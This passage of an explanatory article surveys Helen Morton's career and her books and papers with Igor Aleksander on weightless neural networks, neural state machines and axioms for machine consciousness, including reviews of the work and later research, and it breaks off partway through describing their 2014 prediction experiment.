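# Helen Morton: her career and her work with Igor Aleksander on neural computing and machine consciousness

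## Who is Helen Morton, and what is on record about her career?

Helen Morton is a British academic who wrote three books and a series of papers with the engineer Igor Aleksander on neural networks and machine consciousness. She worked in human sciences and psychology at Brunel University in Uxbridge, west London. She and Aleksander, who spent the later part of his career at Imperial College London, published together from 1990 to 2014.

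The first of the books, *An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990), is a textbook for students who do not read formal mathematics. *Neurons and Symbols* (1993) compares neural networks with accounts of thinking that rely on rules and symbols. Farrington (1994), in *Book reviews*, recommended it to both students and practitioners. The computer scientist David Gamez (2014) described *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012) as setting out a hypothesis about what it is to be a conscious thinking being.

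The little public information about Morton herself consists of affiliations printed under the titles of papers, a line in a publisher's blurb and entries in library catalogues. No biography of her or interview with her has been found.

### The ideas behind the joint work

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Aleksander explained in *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, an article in the engineering magazine *Ingenia*, that each unit, or artificial neuron, receives signals and learns to produce an appropriate output. A designer can train a network to recognise a face, for example, without writing out a rule. The designer shows the network examples, and the neurons change until their outputs are correct. In most networks, training changes numbers called weights, which set how strongly one neuron affects another. Aleksander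 and Morton worked mainly with weightless neurons, which store input patterns in memory along with the output for each.

A state machine is a system whose next state depends on its present state and its input. For example, pressing the button on a lamp with a single push-button turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. Knowing only that someone pressed the button is therefore not enough to tell whether the lamp is now lit. In symbols, s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)), where s(t) is the state at time t, i(t) is the input at that time and f is the rule that determines the next state.

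A neural network becomes a state machine when its outputs feed back into it as inputs. Three neurons that each output 0 or 1 have 8 possible combined states, and ten have 1,024. In *Learning State Prediction Using a Weightless Neural Explorer*, Aleksander and Morton (2014) called a machine whose state is supplied entirely by weightless neurons a "neural state machine". The feedback also provides a kind of memory. In his *Ingenia* article, Aleksander gave the example of a network that has learned the image of a cat. Each neuron outputs its own feature of the cat, such as an ear or the whiskers, in response to the features other neurons output, so the image sustains itself. Given only some of the features, the network recalls the full set.

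Aleksander and Morton (2009), in *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, wrote that research on machine consciousness aims to find out what it is for any system to be conscious and whether an artificial one could be. They added an interest in what conscious machines might contribute to computing. They credited a 2001 workshop with prompting several of the field's projects. The Swartz Foundation, which usually organises meetings on brain science, had brought together philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists to discuss whether a machine could be conscious. The participants disagreed about a good deal, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of the organisers, reported that they agreed that no known law or principle rules out subjective feelings in a machine. The agreement left open how anyone would build such a machine or recognise one. A few years later the field was already varied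 enough that Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, divided it into four areas in order to review it.

Researchers also differ over what they are trying to build. Aleksander's article describes IDA, a program designed by Stan Franklin at the University of Memphis that finds new postings for sailors and corresponds with them by email. IDA might represent Florida only by the letters "FL". It can therefore suggest a posting there without having any state that resembles being in Florida, unless a programmer has put in a description. Aleksander called such designs functional because they aim for the right behaviour, whatever computation produces it. He wanted networks whose internal states depict the world in detail, and his joint papers with Morton pursue that aim.

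### Posts and affiliations

The earliest evidence of a post is publisher's text in AbeBooks' listing for the 1995 second edition of the textbook *Introduction to Neural Computing*, which describes Morton as a lecturer in Brunel's Department of Human Sciences. AbeBooks warns that text on the page may belong to another edition, so the description could instead date from the first edition, published in 1990.

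The next evidence is much later, in the 2009 paper that the pair gave at a European conference on neural networks in Bruges. It lists "Helen B. Morton" at Brunel University, Uxbridge, without naming a department. On 5 July 2012 the researcher Raúl Arrabales Moreno posted an announcement of Aleksander and Morton's *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012) on his website about conscious robots. The announcement lists both authors at Imperial College London and does not mention Brunel. For the 2014 paper, at the same conference series, Morton gave her affiliations as Imperial's Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering and psychology within Brunel's School of Social Sciences.

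Morton seems to have kept her connection with Brunel and added a second one, with Aleksander's department at Imperial, by 2012. The 2012 announcement alone might suggest that she had left Brunel for Imperial, but the 2014 paper makes that unlikely.

The nature of that second connection is unclear, because academics name a university on their papers whether they have a permanent lectureship there or a visiting or honorary position. Aleksander, for example, retired in 2002 and went on publishing from Imperial, where he is now Honorary Emeritus Professor. For Morton, only the line on the AbeBooks page gives a rank. None of these sources gives the dates on which she joined or left either university, or shows whether she moved from human sciences to psychology or Brunel reorganised its departments while she was there.

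Other people also publish as Helen Morton or H. B. Morton, including in anthropology and in neurophysiology, which is close enough to neural networks to cause confusion in a search. In the 2009 paper, Helen B. Morton of Brunel and Aleksander list the 1990 textbook under "Morton, H.B." In the 2014 paper, Helen Morton of Brunel and Imperial and Aleksander list both the 2009 paper and *Aristotle's Laptop* under "H. B. Morton". The publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's page for *Neurons and Symbols* describes that book as the successor to their textbook. These references tie all three books and both conference papers to one person. The remaining papers are linked to her by a shared co-author and subject, which is slightly weaker evidence but hard to explain in any other way.

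### Aleksander, and how the collaboration began

Igor Aleksander became a professor at Brunel in 1974. His best-known work there was WISARD, a machine for recognising visual patterns, which he completed in 1981 with John Stonham, Bruce Wilkie and Eric Conant. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *CRS WISARD and key*, it was one of the first applications of an artificial neural network and could recognise individual human faces. A camera sent an image of a face to the network, and each neuron, simulated with ordinary computer memory chips, stored a sample of the image. WISARD compared later faces with these samples to determine whether they had appeared before. It remained in use for more than 20 years, and its uses included recognising banknotes and voice patterns.

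Aleksander moved to a chair at Imperial in 1984 and later became its head of electrical engineering. He retired in 2002 and then published a series of works on machine consciousness, according to the IT History Society's *Igor Aleksander* page.

It is not known how Aleksander came to write with Morton. Brunel is the obvious link, since both worked there, but he left in 1984, six years before their first joint book, and the earliest evidence found so far of Morton there dates from 1990 at best. She may have arrived by 1984, in which case they could have been colleagues, or they may have met after he left, through Brunel or in some other way. The chapter on WISARD in *An Introduction to Neural Computing* doesn't show that they had a shared history at Brunel, because Aleksander's part in building the machine is enough to explain it.

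Aleksander's own accounts of his work do not fill the gap. He wrote the *Ingenia* article in the first person, about "my laboratory" and "my own approach", and did not mention Morton. Imperial College London's *Igor Aleksander* profile lists two of the joint papers among his selected publications but does not describe the partnership's history. In *Igor Aleksander*, an interview for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Julian Moore asked whether he had ever expected to be discussing conscious machines as a practical possibility. Aleksander said that he had not. He had opposed applying the word "conscious" to technology at all, and when an earlier interviewer suggested that it could describe one of his systems, which formed internal representations of an outside world, he dismissed the idea as "absolute rubbish". In this account, an interviewer prompted his interest in consciousness, which may have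 had nothing to do with how he met Morton.

According to the short biography printed with the *Ingenia* article, Aleksander began concentrating on modelling the brain, in order to explain inner sensations, in 1990, the year of his first joint book with Morton. The matching year is the only evidence that Morton, a colleague from the human sciences, turned him from engineering towards the mind, and the 1990 book is an introduction to neural computing in general. No proper account of how the two began working together has turned up so far. The prefaces of their three books are the most likely place to find one.

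### The joint publications

University library catalogues list the books that Aleksander and Morton wrote together: *An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990; second edition 1995), *Neurons and Symbols* (1993) and *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012). A publication list for Aleksander at Imperial College London gives the fullest details of the two papers from 2007 and 2008.

| Year | Work | Published by or in | Authors | Record |
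|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *An Introduction to Neural Computing* | Chapman and Hall | Aleksander and Morton | Library catalogue |
| 1993 | *Neurons and Symbols: The Stuff That Mind Is Made Of* | Chapman & Hall | Aleksander and Morton | Library catalogue |
| 1995 | *An Introduction to Neural Computing*, second edition | International Thomson Computer Press | Aleksander and Morton | Library catalogue |
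| 2007 | "Phenomenology and digital neural architectures" | *Neural Networks*, volume 20, pages 932–937 | Aleksander and Morton | Imperial College London, publication list |
| 2008 | "Computational studies of consciousness" | *Models of Brain and Mind*, volume 168, pages 77–93 | Aleksander and Morton | Imperial College London, publication list |
| 2009 | "Phenomenal weightless machines" | Proceedings of ESANN 2009, pages 307–312 | Aleksander and Morton | The paper, and the reference list of the 2014 paper |
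| 2009 | "Information or logic in modelling conscious systems" | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, volume 1, pages 185–192 | Aleksander, Gamez and Morton | Imperial College London, staff profile |
| 2012 | *Aristotle's Laptop: The Discovery of Our Informational Mind* | World Scientific | Aleksander and Morton | Library catalogue |
| 2014 | "Learning state prediction using a weightless neural explorer" | Proceedings of ESANN 2014, pages 505–510 | Aleksander and Morton | The paper |

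ESANN is the European Symposium on Artificial Neural Networks, the conference in Bruges.

The table has a twelve-year gap between the textbook's second edition and the 2007 paper. During that time, Aleksander wrote several books on consciousness by himself, including *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World* (2005). It is hard to tell whether he and Morton stopped working together, because both Imperial lists are selections and could easily omit a minor joint paper from those years.

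The publication list at Imperial College London also has *Aristotle's Laptop* under Aleksander's name alone, with a slightly different subtitle. This looks like an abbreviated entry in a list of his own work. Morton appears as co-author in the library catalogue and the 2012 announcement, and she and Aleksander cited the book under both their names in 2014.

David Gamez, who reviewed *Aristotle's Laptop* in 2014, was also the third author of the 2009 journal paper. He knew the subject well and had worked with both of the book's authors, so he was not reviewing it as an outsider.

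## What did her two 1990s books with Aleksander teach about neural networks?

*An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990) covers the main kinds of neural network of its day, including the memory-based networks Aleksander had been building since the 1960s. In *Neurons and Symbols* (1993), Aleksander and Morton used memory-based networks to take a position in a dispute about how thinking works.

### The textbook

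Aleksander and Morton wrote the textbook during what the publisher called a "dramatic reawakening of interest" in neural computing. A reader's log on a University of York website, *Books : reviews*, lists the titles of the textbook's twelve chapters, which run roughly in historical order.

The books begin with the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. In the trainable version that followed, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The perceptron, an early network of such neurons, learns by the delta rule, which adjusts the weights after each mistake to reduce the error.

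The next chapter is about what Aleksander and Morton call the hard learning problem. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a simple perceptron cannot learn some tasks, and interest in neural networks collapsed. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least θ. The input 00 must give 0, so θ must be greater than zero. The inputs 10 and 01 must each give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the input 11 also gives 1. It should give 0, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

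In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way round the problem. They placed extra neurons between the inputs and the outputs, and passed the error at the output back through the network to work out how each weight should change. The textbook calls this error propagation and covers it after chapters on building neurons in hardware, on Aleksander's face-recognising machine WISARD, on Hopfield networks, which settle into stored patterns, and on Boltzmann machines, which add random noise so that a network can escape from a wrong pattern. It then covers further types of network, "logical memory neurons" (the weightless kind), and applications in speech, language and vision.

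In *An introduction to neural computing by Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton*, Parfitt (1991) reviewed the first edition for the *Knowledge Engineering Review* and recommended it as a starting point for serious study. Parfitt, a research fellow at IBM's UK Scientific Centre, thought AI specialists would feel at home because Aleksander and Morton describe networks from the first chapter with truth tables, which list the output for every possible input. Truth tables were a natural choice for them because a weightless neuron is close to a truth table that training fills in.

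Parfitt had only small complaints. Newcomers would not find "back propagation", the more common name for error propagation, in the index. A separate software package, Cortex, let readers run the networks in the book. Parfitt found it easy to use but its manual rather brief, and the package cost £100, more than six times the price of the book. Parfitt ends the review by calling the book an "ideal introductory text for the sceptic" because it is rigorous and free of hype.

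Aleksander and Morton expanded the book from 255 pages to 284 for the second edition, which appeared in 1995. The blurb in Wob's bookseller listing, *Introduction to Neural Computing by Igor Aleksander*, mentions new or updated material on neurocontrol (using networks to control machinery), pattern analysis and dynamic systems.

### How a weightless neuron works

In a chapter called *Weightless memory based networks*, Aleksander and Morton described an artificial neuron as an "intelligent lookup table". Their 2014 conference paper has the clearest definition of this table. The neuron has n inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. During training it stores each input pattern with the correct output. When given a new pattern, it measures the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ) between that pattern and every stored one, then gives the output stored with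 the nearest. If the nearest patterns are equally close but have different outputs, the neuron picks 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose a neuron with four inputs has learned only two things: 0000 should give 0, and 1111 should give 1.

| New input | Distance from 0000 | Distance from 1111 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0011 | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1, at random |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

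After two training examples, the neuron always outputs 0 for five of the 16 possible inputs and always outputs 1 for another five. For the remaining six, which all have two 0s and two 1s, it outputs 0 or 1 at random.

Further training changes the neuron's answers to similar patterns. If the neuron now learns that 0011 should give 1, its answer to 0011 is no longer random. But 0001, which used to give 0, is now one step from both 0000 and 0011, so the neuron answers that pattern at random instead. The experimenter can also limit how far the neuron generalises. Aleksander and Morton had it answer at random whenever the nearest stored pattern was further away than the limit. With a limit of zero, the neuron in the table would give a definite answer only to the patterns it had been taught. Their 2009 paper, *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, also covers contradictory training. If a neuron learns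 that a pattern should give 1 and later that it should give 0, the neuron erases the entry and goes back to answering at random.

A neuron with weights learns the same two examples without storing patterns, usually through many small adjustments. With all four weights at 1, thresholds of 2 and 3 both fit the examples, but the neuron outputs 1 for 0011 with the first threshold and 0 with the second, although the examples give no basis for either answer. The weightless neuron learns each example in one presentation, and its output for 0011 is random because it hasn't learned what to output for that pattern.

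A weightless neuron can also handle exclusive-or, because it can store all four cases. *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems* (Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues, 2009), an overview that Morton co-wrote, gave this as an advantage over neurons with weights. But the neuron cannot work out a missing case from the other three. If it has seen only 00→0, 01→1 and 10→1, it will answer 1 for 11 instead of 0, because both of the nearest patterns gave 1.

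The drawback is memory, because a complete table for n inputs has 2ⁿ entries. Four inputs need only 16 bits, but *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) points out that 64 inputs would need 2⁶⁴ addresses for a single neuron. Storing only the training examples avoids this and takes n + 1 bits per example. In the fully connected network of the 2014 paper, each neuron had 81 inputs and learned from 70 examples, which comes to 5,740 bits per neuron.

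WISARD's neurons were simpler and did not measure distances. Each one output 1 only if it had seen exactly the same sample of the image in training. The machine could generalise because it combined the outputs of many neurons. Aleksander and colleagues explained that it had one group of neurons for each class of image and counted how many in each group output 1. If 90 neurons in one group output 1 for a new image and 60 did in the next best group, WISARD assigned the image to the first group's class, with a confidence of (90 − 60)/90, or one third. Larger samples made the machine more exact but worse at coping with variation.

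The overview also cites the 1990 textbook for proposing a neuron whose memory can hold a range of values between 0 and 1 and change them gradually. So the book seems to have done more than summarize other people's work. The overview credits the proposal to Aleksander, and its reference list omits Morton's name from the book's entry.

### The dispute over symbols

In the 1980s researchers argued over what kind of theory could explain thinking. Supporters of the symbolic approach held that thinking, like a computer program, applies rules to symbols such as words or logical statements. Connectionists thought that networks of neurons explained it, and that knowledge can be spread over many units without any written rules. The publisher's synopsis of *Neurons and Symbols* on Blackwell's website describes a "fierce contemporary debate" that drew in engineers, psychologists, philosophers and linguists.

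In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made one of the best-known arguments against neural networks. They argued that networks are poor models of cognition because they lack "systematicity", as Harnad (1990) put it in *Symbols and Nets*, a review of the book that reprinted their paper. Systematicity means that certain abilities come together, so that anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". A rule that accepts any subject and object guarantees this, but a network that has learned one sentence may be unable to handle the other.

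As a compromise, Aleksander and Morton proposed describing both kinds of system as state machines. A program's state is the contents of its memory, and the state of a network with feedback is the pattern of its neurons' outputs. In both, a rule f determines the next state. A programmer writes this rule for a program, while a network acquires it through training.

The mathematics behind this was already known. According to *A modular architecture for transparent computation* (2016), Stephen Kleene in 1956 and Minsky in 1967 had shown that networks of simple threshold neurons are equivalent to finite-state machines. Aleksander and Morton applied the idea to the arguments about cognition and put learning at the centre.

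The equivalence leaves the dispute partly open. It means that for any finite set of rules, some network behaves in the same way, but not that the network could learn that behaviour from a reasonable number of examples, which is the harder part of the systematicity problem. A supporter of symbols could also accept the whole argument and reply that the network is only the hardware that runs the rules.

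### Feedback and attractors

Four copies of the neuron in the table above are enough to make a small neural state machine with no outside input. Each neuron's four inputs are connected to the outputs of all four neurons, including its own. The four outputs together are the state of the network. At each step, every neuron takes the current state as its input, and its output becomes part of the next state.

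If the network starts at 0111, every neuron outputs 1, so the next state is 1111. It stays there because 1111 also makes every neuron output 1. Likewise, if it starts at 0001, it moves to 0000 and stays there. Both 1111 and 0000 are attractors, meaning states to which a network returns from similar or incomplete starting states.

From 0011, all four neurons output 0 or 1 at random, so the next state is equally likely to be any of the 16. In ten of those, the network is at an attractor or one step away from it. From the other six, the next state is again random. The chance that the network is still in one of those six states after five steps is (6/16)⁵, or less than 1%.

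To respond to the world, the neurons also need connections to an outside input. Aleksander and colleagues described the general neural unit, in which each neuron samples some of the input and some of the network's own state. In 1991, between the two books, Aleksander and Morton published a paper on how well this unit retrieves what it has learned.

Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, tested the same principle, without Morton, in a network of 98 × 98 weightless neurons. They trained it to hold four pictures of famous faces as stable states. When each neuron had 32 connections to randomly chosen others, the network consistently settled into one of the four faces. In one run that started from random dots, a face had emerged by the fourth step. With only six connections per neuron, the faces of Einstein and Mandela merged into one confused image. Both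 pictures have large white areas, so many neurons received the same six bits from each picture but had to give different outputs, which made their outputs random.

The pattern of connections mattered too. When Aleksander and Gamez connected each neuron only to a 5 × 5 patch around it, the network could still restore a face from a noisy copy. But from a random start it settled into a patchwork of several faces, and in 30 tests no two patchworks were the same. So a network can settle into patterns other than the ones it has stored.

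A mind also has to move from one state to another, and getting a network to do this is harder than getting it to settle into one state. Almost thirty years after *Neurons and Symbols*, Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* that Hopfield networks still had no general way of switching between attractors in response to input. They gave rules for building any finite-state machine into such a network.

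### How reviewers received *Neurons and Symbols*

In *Book reviews*, published in the *Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1994, Jonathan Farrington of University College London called the book timely because the symbolic approach had much more theory behind it than connectionism did. He found the explanation of attractors clear, and described how Aleksander and Morton represent goals and actions in a neural state machine and consider what happens when parts of it are damaged. They freely admitted that some of this was speculation. Farrington warned that some of the longer examples take patience.

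His main complaint was about fairness. Aleksander and Morton refer repeatedly to how poorly symbolic systems learn, but they leave out Allen Newell's later work on Soar, a symbolic system that learns by saving the result of each problem it works through as a new rule. The complaint is serious because they preferred networks for their ability to learn, and Soar was an obvious counterexample to their claim about symbolic systems.

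Farrington was also unsure what to conclude from the comparison of the two approaches. He asked whether, once the reader sees every process as a state machine, these machines are symbolic, neural or an abstraction of both. He wondered whether this view might be reductionist, though still useful. Stuart Jackson (1994), in *Connection Science*, and Miroslav Kubat of the University of Ottawa (1997), among others, also reviewed the book.

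### Weightless networks today

Weightless networks never joined the mainstream, but researchers still work on them. One long-standing problem is saturation, which *TsetlinWiSARD* (2026) explains: when a WISARD-type network sees very many examples, most of its memory fills with 1s, and every class begins to recognise everything. In the usual remedy, called bleaching, the network counts how often each pattern occurred in training. If two classes tie, it ignores the rarer patterns and scores the classes again, as França, De Gregorio and colleagues described in *Advances in Weightless Neural Systems* (2014).

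In April 2026, Coda, De Gregorio and colleagues went further in *Enhancing classification performance at the RAM-neuron level* by giving more influence to the neurons that best distinguish the classes. They tested this on 41 datasets, and average accuracy rose by between 0.25 and 0.77 percentage points, depending on the test. They cited the 1990 textbook as their source for WISARD. They described their network as still fully weightless, although multiplying each neuron's vote by a number is rather like using a weight.

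A newer type, the differentiable weightless network, keeps the lookup tables but trains them gradually, with the methods used for ordinary neural networks. It no longer learns in a single presentation, but it is more accurate, and once trained it can run on very small chips. In *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025), such networks identified people's physical activities with about 96% accuracy, using at most 104 billionths of a joule per sample. The conventional models compared used at least 77,000 times as much energy. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) has similar results for controlling machines, with each action taking two or three ticks of the chip's clock.

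According to *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026), researchers had previously tested differentiable weightless networks almost entirely on classifying small images. The paper extends them to visual reasoning puzzles, but relies on a separate network to pick out the objects in each picture first.

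## How did their joint papers propose to build conscious states into a network?

By the mid-1990s Aleksander and Morton had described networks that could store a picture and restore it from a fragment. In their joint papers from 2007 onwards, they asked what else a network's state would need to count as conscious. They started from Aleksander's earlier list of five features of experience.

### The five axioms

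Aleksander published the list in 2003 with Barry Dunmall, who also designed the simulation software Aleksander used, and returned to it in his 2005 book *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World*. His 2004 slides for a conference tutorial, in *Models Consciousness*, set out the method. He begins by introspecting and writing down something that being conscious feels like to him, then asks what mechanism could produce the same thing in a machine.

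Aleksander and Dunmall presented the axioms as formal statements of intuitive beliefs and invited others to add more. The axioms differ from mathematical ones in that nobody proves theorems from them. "Perception" later became "presence", and "planning" became "volition". In *Designing Conscious Systems*, Aleksander (2009) paired each axiom with a mechanism.

| Axiom | In the first person | Proposed mechanism |
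|---|---|---|
| Presence | I feel that I am at the centre of a world "out there" | The network links what it senses to the movements that gathered it |
| Imagination | I can remember experiences and make up new ones | Feedback keeps a sequence of states going without sensory input |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Movements of the eyes and body select part of the scene |
| Volition | I can choose what I want and act to get it | A need such as hunger steers the network through remembered sequences that lead to food |
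| Emotion | I can judge a plan by how things went before | Part of the network rates states by past rewards and setbacks |

Only the first of these was worked out in any depth. Aleksander described volition and emotion as subjects of current research. He suggested that when ratings of different plans conflicted, the system might settle the conflict arbitrarily, and that this could give it a certain feeling of freedom.

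Consciousness is a first-person phenomenon, and in 2007 Aleksander and Morton argued that axioms which include the sense of a self in a perceived world were an appropriate way to study it scientifically. Breaking consciousness into five parts gives researchers something definite to look for in an animal or a machine. Aleksander made a similar point in his slides about the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. He agreed that only a bat can answer it, but thought people could find out what a bat's brain must do for the bat to know what it is like.

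In *Axioms, properties and criteria*, first published in 2008, Clowes and Seth (2023) objected to using axioms as a plan for building a conscious artefact. They distinguished a strong approach, which makes the thing itself, from a weak approach, which simulates its key mechanisms. An artificial heart pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart helps people work out how hearts pump. Because the strong approach needs a mature theory to begin with, they wanted researchers to use artificial consciousness to develop theories, by turning the properties of consciousness into criteria based on mechanisms. Such models might show that properties which seem distinct have a common basis, and a fixed list of five could make this harder to discover. Presence and attention, for instance, both rely on signals about movement in Aleksander's scheme, so they may not be separate.

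Aleksander had already conceded part of this. In the 2004 slides he wrote that the five axioms seemed necessary, but that a sufficient set might be very large and depend on the investigator. Anyone who wants to build a conscious machine needs a sufficient set. In 2009 he also wrote that there is no licence to call a machine conscious, and that it is wrong to pretend that such a machine is conscious in the way a living organism is. Given those concessions, his models look much like the theory-building that Clowes and Seth recommended, and their objection applies mainly to describing the results as conscious machines.

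### The machine's point of view

Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view. According to Calì's *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology* (2022), Aleksander and Morton proposed a definition in 2007 that would let the word apply to machines. They called a system "synthetically phenomenological" if and only if it contains machinery that represents what the world, and the system within it, seem like from the system's own point of view. A camera that stores a photograph of a room does not qualify, because nothing in the camera represents where it is in the room. The definition concerns awareness of the outside world, which Calì contrasts with the private sensations that philosophers call qualia.

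Aleksander and Morton applied their ideas to two existing designs in a 2007 book chapter, "Depictive Architectures for Synthetic Phenomenology". One was Murray Shanahan's version of Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete and the winner broadcasts its content to all the others. Shanahan built his version from weightless neurons and had it broadcast visual data. The other was Aleksander's "kernel architecture", an abstract plan for models based on the five axioms.

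In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a reviewer of Aleksander and Morton's chapter thought the project mostly very successful. But the reviewer doubted their suggestion that only the weakness of our senses prevents perfect knowledge of the world, because perceivers take an active part in organising what they experience. The reviewer also objected to their treatment of presence, arguing that to feel at the centre of a world out there, a system must also represent a "here" from which it looks out. The reviewer concluded that the axioms describe self-consciousness, which is more than simple awareness of one's surroundings. If that is right, presence is a demanding place to start, since an animal might see the world without any idea of itself.

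The review is not entirely independent. Aleksander was one of the article's nine authors, although a single person wrote the review of each chapter.

### Iconic learning and the crow

The 2009 conference paper *Phenomenal Weightless Machines* explains how a network could acquire states with the right kind of content. In a functional design, pain is whatever state makes the system inclined to say "ouch", an example Aleksander and Morton took from the philosopher Ned Block. They wanted instead a state that guides behaviour because it directly reflects the world, which they called a phenomenal state.

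Morton and Aleksander proposed to create conscious states by iconic learning. Every weightless neuron has a teaching input, which sets the output the neuron should store during training. In iconic learning, the designer connects each neuron's teaching input to one point of the sensory picture. The neuron's ordinary inputs randomly sample both the picture and the network's state, as in the general neural unit.

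If P is the picture and Q is the network's state, neuron j stores this rule at each training step:

(sample of P, sample of Q) → the value of P at point j

After training, the neurons' outputs together reproduce the picture, or a sampling of it. The feedback can maintain this copy after the picture has changed. If the designer trains the network on a series of pictures, each state can lead to the next.

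Gamez (2014) explained in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness* that the mapping from data to neurons can be arbitrary as long as it is consistent. The copy therefore need not look like a picture to someone inspecting the network. But iconic learning does rule out schemes in which a single neuron stands for a whole object.

As an example, Aleksander and Morton modelled Betty, a crow that zoologists at Oxford had studied for her tool-making. The network had 144 × 144 neurons (20,736), and its input was a picture of the same size. Each neuron had 288 inputs, half from the picture and half from the network's state, so it sampled less than 1% of each. They trained the network by showing it a sequence of pictures in which the crow makes a tool and gets a canister of food out of a jar.

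Afterwards, a picture of the canister in the jar with a bendable rod alone set off the rest of the sequence inside the network. Aleksander and Morton described this as imagining a future action. When the jar was empty, the network entered a different sequence, in which the crow does nothing.

The model recalls a solution that someone has shown it, which is much easier than finding one. The paper gives one illustration and no measurements, so it is hard to tell how reliably the recall worked. The size of the model is also slightly uncertain. Aleksander's own 2009 article describes the same network, but gives 288 inputs per neuron in the text and 144 in the caption. The caption also gives 2,076 neurons, apparently because a digit is missing from 20,736.

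Aleksander and Morton called the crow model only "quasi-phenomenal" because its states show the scene in the third person, as an onlooker would see it. A phenomenal state should show the world from the point of view of whoever is having the experience.

They also used their approach to answer what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem. In their summary, Chalmers argues that science can find correlations between the physical and the subjective but cannot prove that one implies the other. Aleksander and Morton replied with automata theory, the mathematics of state machines. The physical structure of a network constrains which states it can have and how one follows another, and iconic learning fills those states with content from the world. This explains how a physical system can have states about a jar and a canister, but Chalmers could accept all of it and still ask why being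 in one of those states should feel like anything.

### From the nose to the ear

Aleksander and Morton used the presence axiom to get from the onlooker's view to a first-person one. When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts but the world seems to stay where it is. A network with a sense of presence would likewise have to compensate for its own movements.

Their example is an eye looking at a face. Only the fovea, the small centre of the retina, sees in fine detail, so the eye takes in the face piece by piece. It looks first at the nose, at coordinates (0,0), and the network forms a copy of the nose in the group of neurons with that label. The gaze then moves slightly to the ear, at (1,0). The ear now falls on the same part of the retina as the nose did, so a network that used only the retinal image would replace the nose with the ear. But the signal that moved the eye also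 selects a new group of neurons, centred on (1,0), and the copy of the ear forms there.

This process, called muscular indexing, gives the network a state that covers more of the face than the eye can see sharply at once, with each feature in its proper place. For larger movements, such as turning the head, the same neurons instead go into a new state, and the network learns which state follows which movement.

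Aleksander calls the result depiction, which means representing the world as "out there" by linking sensory states to the body movements that gathered them. Depiction may also help explain why people experience a single scene even though the brain handles colour, motion and shape in separate areas. Gamez reports that Aleksander and Morton later suggested that signals about movement and posture tie these separate pieces to one region of space.

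There is some evidence that brains combine the two kinds of signal. Aleksander listed 13 studies in his 2004 slides, including research on cells in the visual system whose activity depends on the direction of gaze. These studies support the mechanism but do not show that it produces the feeling of being in a world.

The 2009 paper describes muscular indexing but does not test it, and the crow model does not use it. Aleksander had earlier worked on a mobile robot that, according to the slides, depicted the world from its own point of view. It could recall things it was not attending to, look for a colour that interested it, and decide what it wanted and get it. Aleksander counted the last of these as half of the fourth axiom.

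Gamez thought depiction needed a stricter definition. A researcher cannot call a state depictive merely because it is connected to a layer of neurons labelled "motor data". He wanted an algorithm that could measure depiction, and had suggested one in 2008. Without such a measure, whether a network has presence depends largely on how its designer describes it.

### Learning to predict its own moves

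In their 2014 paper, Aleksander and Morton asked how a machine might "become conscious of" the effects of its own actions. They simulated a world of 9 × 9 points in which a black 3 × 3 square marked the position of an "entity". The square had nine possible positions that did not overlap. The world was toroidal, so a square that left one edge came back at the opposite one.

The entity moved at random, with a probability of 1/8 each for up, down, left and right, and 1/2 for standing still. It had to predict what the world would look like next. Any position could lead to five outcomes, so the entity also needed a signal indicating which action it was about to take. Aleksander and Morton compared this signal to proprioception, the sense of one's own body and its movements.

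Each training step had four parts:

1. The entity generated a random action.
2. Its network of 81 weightless neurons predicted the next state of the world.
3. The world changed.
4. Iconic learning corrected the prediction by copying the actual state into the network.

Aleksander and Morton counted the correct predictions in runs of ten steps and gave one typical series:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
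|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The network learned what a position looks like before it learned to predict the correct position. In the first run, seven of its ten predictions showed a proper black square in one of the nine positions. After that run, all of its predictions did.

The early scores are not very impressive, because the entity stood still half the time and always predicting "no change" would get about five out of ten right. The later scores are surprisingly good. Nine positions and five actions make 45 combinations, of which 36 involve a move. Each of those 36 comes up about once in 72 steps, so 70 random steps would on average leave more than a dozen of them untried. A neuron that copies the answer to the most similar stored example has no obvious way to get an untried move right. The four perfect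 runs in a row may have been partly luck, but Aleksander and Morton reported no repeats or averages that would show whether they were.

They then repeated the experiment with each neuron receiving signals from fewer of the others. They wanted to see the effect of this change because Giulio Tononi's theory links consciousness to how far the parts of a system jointly produce its state. Confidence in the table is 100% minus the average noise in the predictions.

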